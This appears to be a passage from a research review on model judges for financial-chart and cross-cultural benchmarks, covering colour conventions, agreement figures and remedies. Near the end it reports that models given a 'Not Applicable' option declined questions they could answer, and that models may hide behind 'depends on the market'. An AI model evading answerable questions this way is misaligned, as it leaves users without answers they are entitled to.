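The people and GPT-5.6 also used the same criteria, including the same rounding rules and date boundaries. Using shared criteria is a sensible way to test whether a judge can follow instructions, but it can't reveal a mistake in them. GPT-5.6's published instructions also don't specify which colour marks a rise, though GPT-5.6 could sometimes infer the rule from the tested model's code, which was part of the record.

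GPT-5.6 also guided the collection of training examples for Zhang and colleagues' own model, Fin-Thinker. The audit shows no sign of bias towards Fin-Thinker in its judging. GPT-5.6 accepted 38 of the 39 Fin-Thinker answers that people found supported and none of the 11 that they didn't. But if a teacher and judge share a default reading, the teacher could pass it on in training and the judge could then approve it in testing. Only a reference answer or a person with another reading would catch this.

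GPT-5.6 also labelled hallucinations, meaning invented or contradicted claims, in 1,200 responses from each of five set-ups. The 97% figure doesn't apply to those labels because the human audit covered only the decisions about support.

### The same judge in another country

Suppose a model judge agrees with people at home on 97% of two-answer questions. Abroad, 20% of the questions depend on a rule that is reversed there, and the judge keeps using its home rule. Its agreement with people there could fall to about 78%.

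Of 1,000 foreign questions, 800 don't depend on the rule, and the judge agrees with local people on 776 of them (97%). On the other 200, its usual answer is wrong, so it agrees with local people only on the 6 (3%) where an ordinary mistake happens to cancel out the wrong rule. In total, it agrees with them on 782 of the 1,000 questions, or about 78%.

More generally, if a is the agreement at home and r is the share of reversed questions, the agreement abroad is

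a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If agreement is 97% at home, it falls to about 89% when 8% of the questions are reversed, and to 3% when all of them are. If the two answers are equally common, kappa falls from 0.94 at home to 0.56 when 20% of the questions are reversed.

The judge is as good as ever on four-fifths of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest, but a figure of 78% might make it look weaker overall. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for questions whose answers depend on a local rule.

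They also need local people to label the answers. If raters from the judge's home country labelled the foreign charts by their own rule, agreement would stay at 97%, hiding the problem. The local check can be small. With 50 randomly chosen questions, the judge in this example would agree with local people on about 39, compared with 48 or 49 at home.

### The case against model judges

Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *FinChart-Bench* that vision-language models aren't reliable enough to act as automatic evaluators when researchers build a benchmark. Part of their evidence comes from collecting the charts. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find charts in company presentations from 2015 to 2024. People then discarded 47% of the roughly 133,000 images it extracted because they were incomplete, irrelevant or otherwise unsuitable.

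Among 26 models tested on the finished benchmark, the best score on questions that required reasoning or calculation was 63.6%. Models did badly on plain bar and line charts, where they had to read values off the axis, and much better when the chart printed the values. Advanced models also tended to struggle with the same types of chart.

This evidence has some value, but none of it directly tests judging. Finding charts on slides is a different task from scoring an answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small model. The people who checked its work also rejected charts for being too simple, too complex or borderline, so the 47% isn't an error rate.

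The results matter most for a judge that has to work out the answer itself. GPT-4.1 drafted the benchmark's questions and answers, which people then corrected, but it got only 62.5% of the reasoning questions right when Shu and colleagues later tested it. A model with that score couldn't be trusted to grade those questions without a reference answer.

The high agreement on FinKLineBench came from an easier task. GPT-5.6 was told what evidence an answer needed and was shown the tested model's full working. It is also newer than any model Shu and colleagues tested. The two papers are therefore compatible, because a model may be good at checking work against a correct standard but bad at supplying that standard.

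Shu and colleagues limited every answer to "True", "False", a letter or a number, so a program could compare it with the reference answer and no model judge was needed. This keeps a judge's default reading out of the scoring, but the reference answers can still reflect the default readings of the people who corrected them.

### How judges compare with people from two countries

Lee, Sharma and colleagues compared model judges with American and mainland Chinese raters in *Jury Duty* (2026). They generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American themes and half with Chinese. Five people from each group answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China may see it as fresh and reliable.

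Raters within each group mostly agreed, but the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). The researchers had deliberately included many images that would divide the two groups. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated the same images.

| Images | Judges' average distance from American raters | Judges' average distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
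| American themes | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese themes | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The judges' scores were closer to those of the local raters for both kinds of image, which could suggest that the judges knew both sets of norms. A simpler explanation is that they scored all images generously, which could account for much of their agreement with Chinese raters. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images that Americans rated very low. On average, they rated American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, while American raters rated them 2.20 points higher and Chinese raters rated them 0.85 points lower.

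Lee and colleagues tried to correct this by telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person. The judges' ratings were closer to those of local raters when this persona matched the image (an average distance of 0.81) than when it didn't (1.09). But the most effective American persona gave low ratings to only 22–27% of the images that American raters had scored 2 or below. Showing the judges five rated examples didn't help, and it barely mattered which country's raters had supplied them.

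The study had only ten raters, all familiar with both cultures, so the differences between the two populations may be larger than it found. It also concerns opinions, whereas a red price on a default Shanghai screen has a correct meaning. A model judge might follow a stated colour rule much more reliably than it imitates another country's tastes.

Model judges do better on more factual questions. In *Pothen* (2026), a model judge checked other models' answers about cultural objects, including which culture an object came from. It agreed with the final human labels 88.05% of the time, with a kappa of 0.759. The human annotators had agreed with one another at almost the same rate before resolving their disagreements.

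Agreement also varies with the set-up. *M4-RAG* (2025) compared a judge's scores with those of five people on questions about images from many cultures. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 with one system for retrieving background information and 0.43 with another. A judge's agreement figure from one version of a test may therefore not apply to another version.

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found a similar problem when judges chose the best of several generated images for 300 culturally specific prompts. Judges can favour whichever image comes first, so Seo repeated each choice with the images in a different order. For a judge with 4 billion parameters, the choices that stayed the same were much better than random. For a judge with 8 billion, keeping only those choices mostly discarded good ones. Researchers who replace a judge should repeat their checks on the new one.

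There appears to be no comparable study of model judges and local raters for interface designs or stock-market colours.

### Which remedy fixes which problem

| Remedy | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge the local rule | The judge doesn't have to guess which rule applies | The rule may be wrong for that screen, or the judge may ignore it |
| Give the judge a reference answer | The judge can compare answers without interpreting the colour | A wrong reference penalises correct replies |
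| Have people from the region check a sample | They can find mistakes that the judge and the reference share | They may disagree or assume different app settings |
| Accept "depends on the market" | Careful replies don't lose marks when the image has no single answer | Models may use it to avoid questions that do have one |

Giving the judge the local rule is the easiest remedy, since the rule can be one sentence, such as "On this screen, red marks a rise." The rule should describe the screen rather than the country, because users can change the colours. Researchers can withhold it from the tested model, so the test can still measure whether that model knows it.

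Written criteria can work fairly well even for more abstract judgements. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, asked three model judges whether generated images expressed values such as individualism. Each judge had to identify something visible in the image and explain how it met a written definition, and at least two had to agree. The resulting labels matched those of human reviewers 84.2% of the time (kappa 0.65), although the check covered only 60 images.

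For most chart questions, a reference answer is better than a stated rule, because the judge has less to work out. Researchers can calculate the reference answer from the original prices, as in the colour-swap test. For screenshots without price data, someone who uses the app shown should write or check the reference answer, preferably before seeing a model's draft.

Local raters are most valuable for questions that no calculation can settle, such as those about gestures and manners. Because raters are expensive, it makes sense to have them check the questions most likely to depend on a local rule, plus a random sample to catch the ones nobody expected. Where two groups disagree, Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's agreement with each group separately. An average could make a judge that matches only one group look moderately good for both.

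When Gan and colleagues let models answer "Not Applicable" to any question, most scores fell, partly because models declined questions they could have answered. GPT-4o mini dropped from 57.3% to 41.3%. A scorer should therefore give "depends on the market" full marks only if the reply also gives the answer under each convention. If the screen has a legend, the same reply should lose marks because the legend settles the question.

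Researchers can also run a colour-swap test on the judge. They would show it a red price and the reply "the share rose", once with a note that the screen uses mainland China's default colours and once with a note that it uses American ones. The judge should accept the reply the first time and reject it the second. A judge that gives the same verdict both times in every pair would have a group accuracy of 0%.
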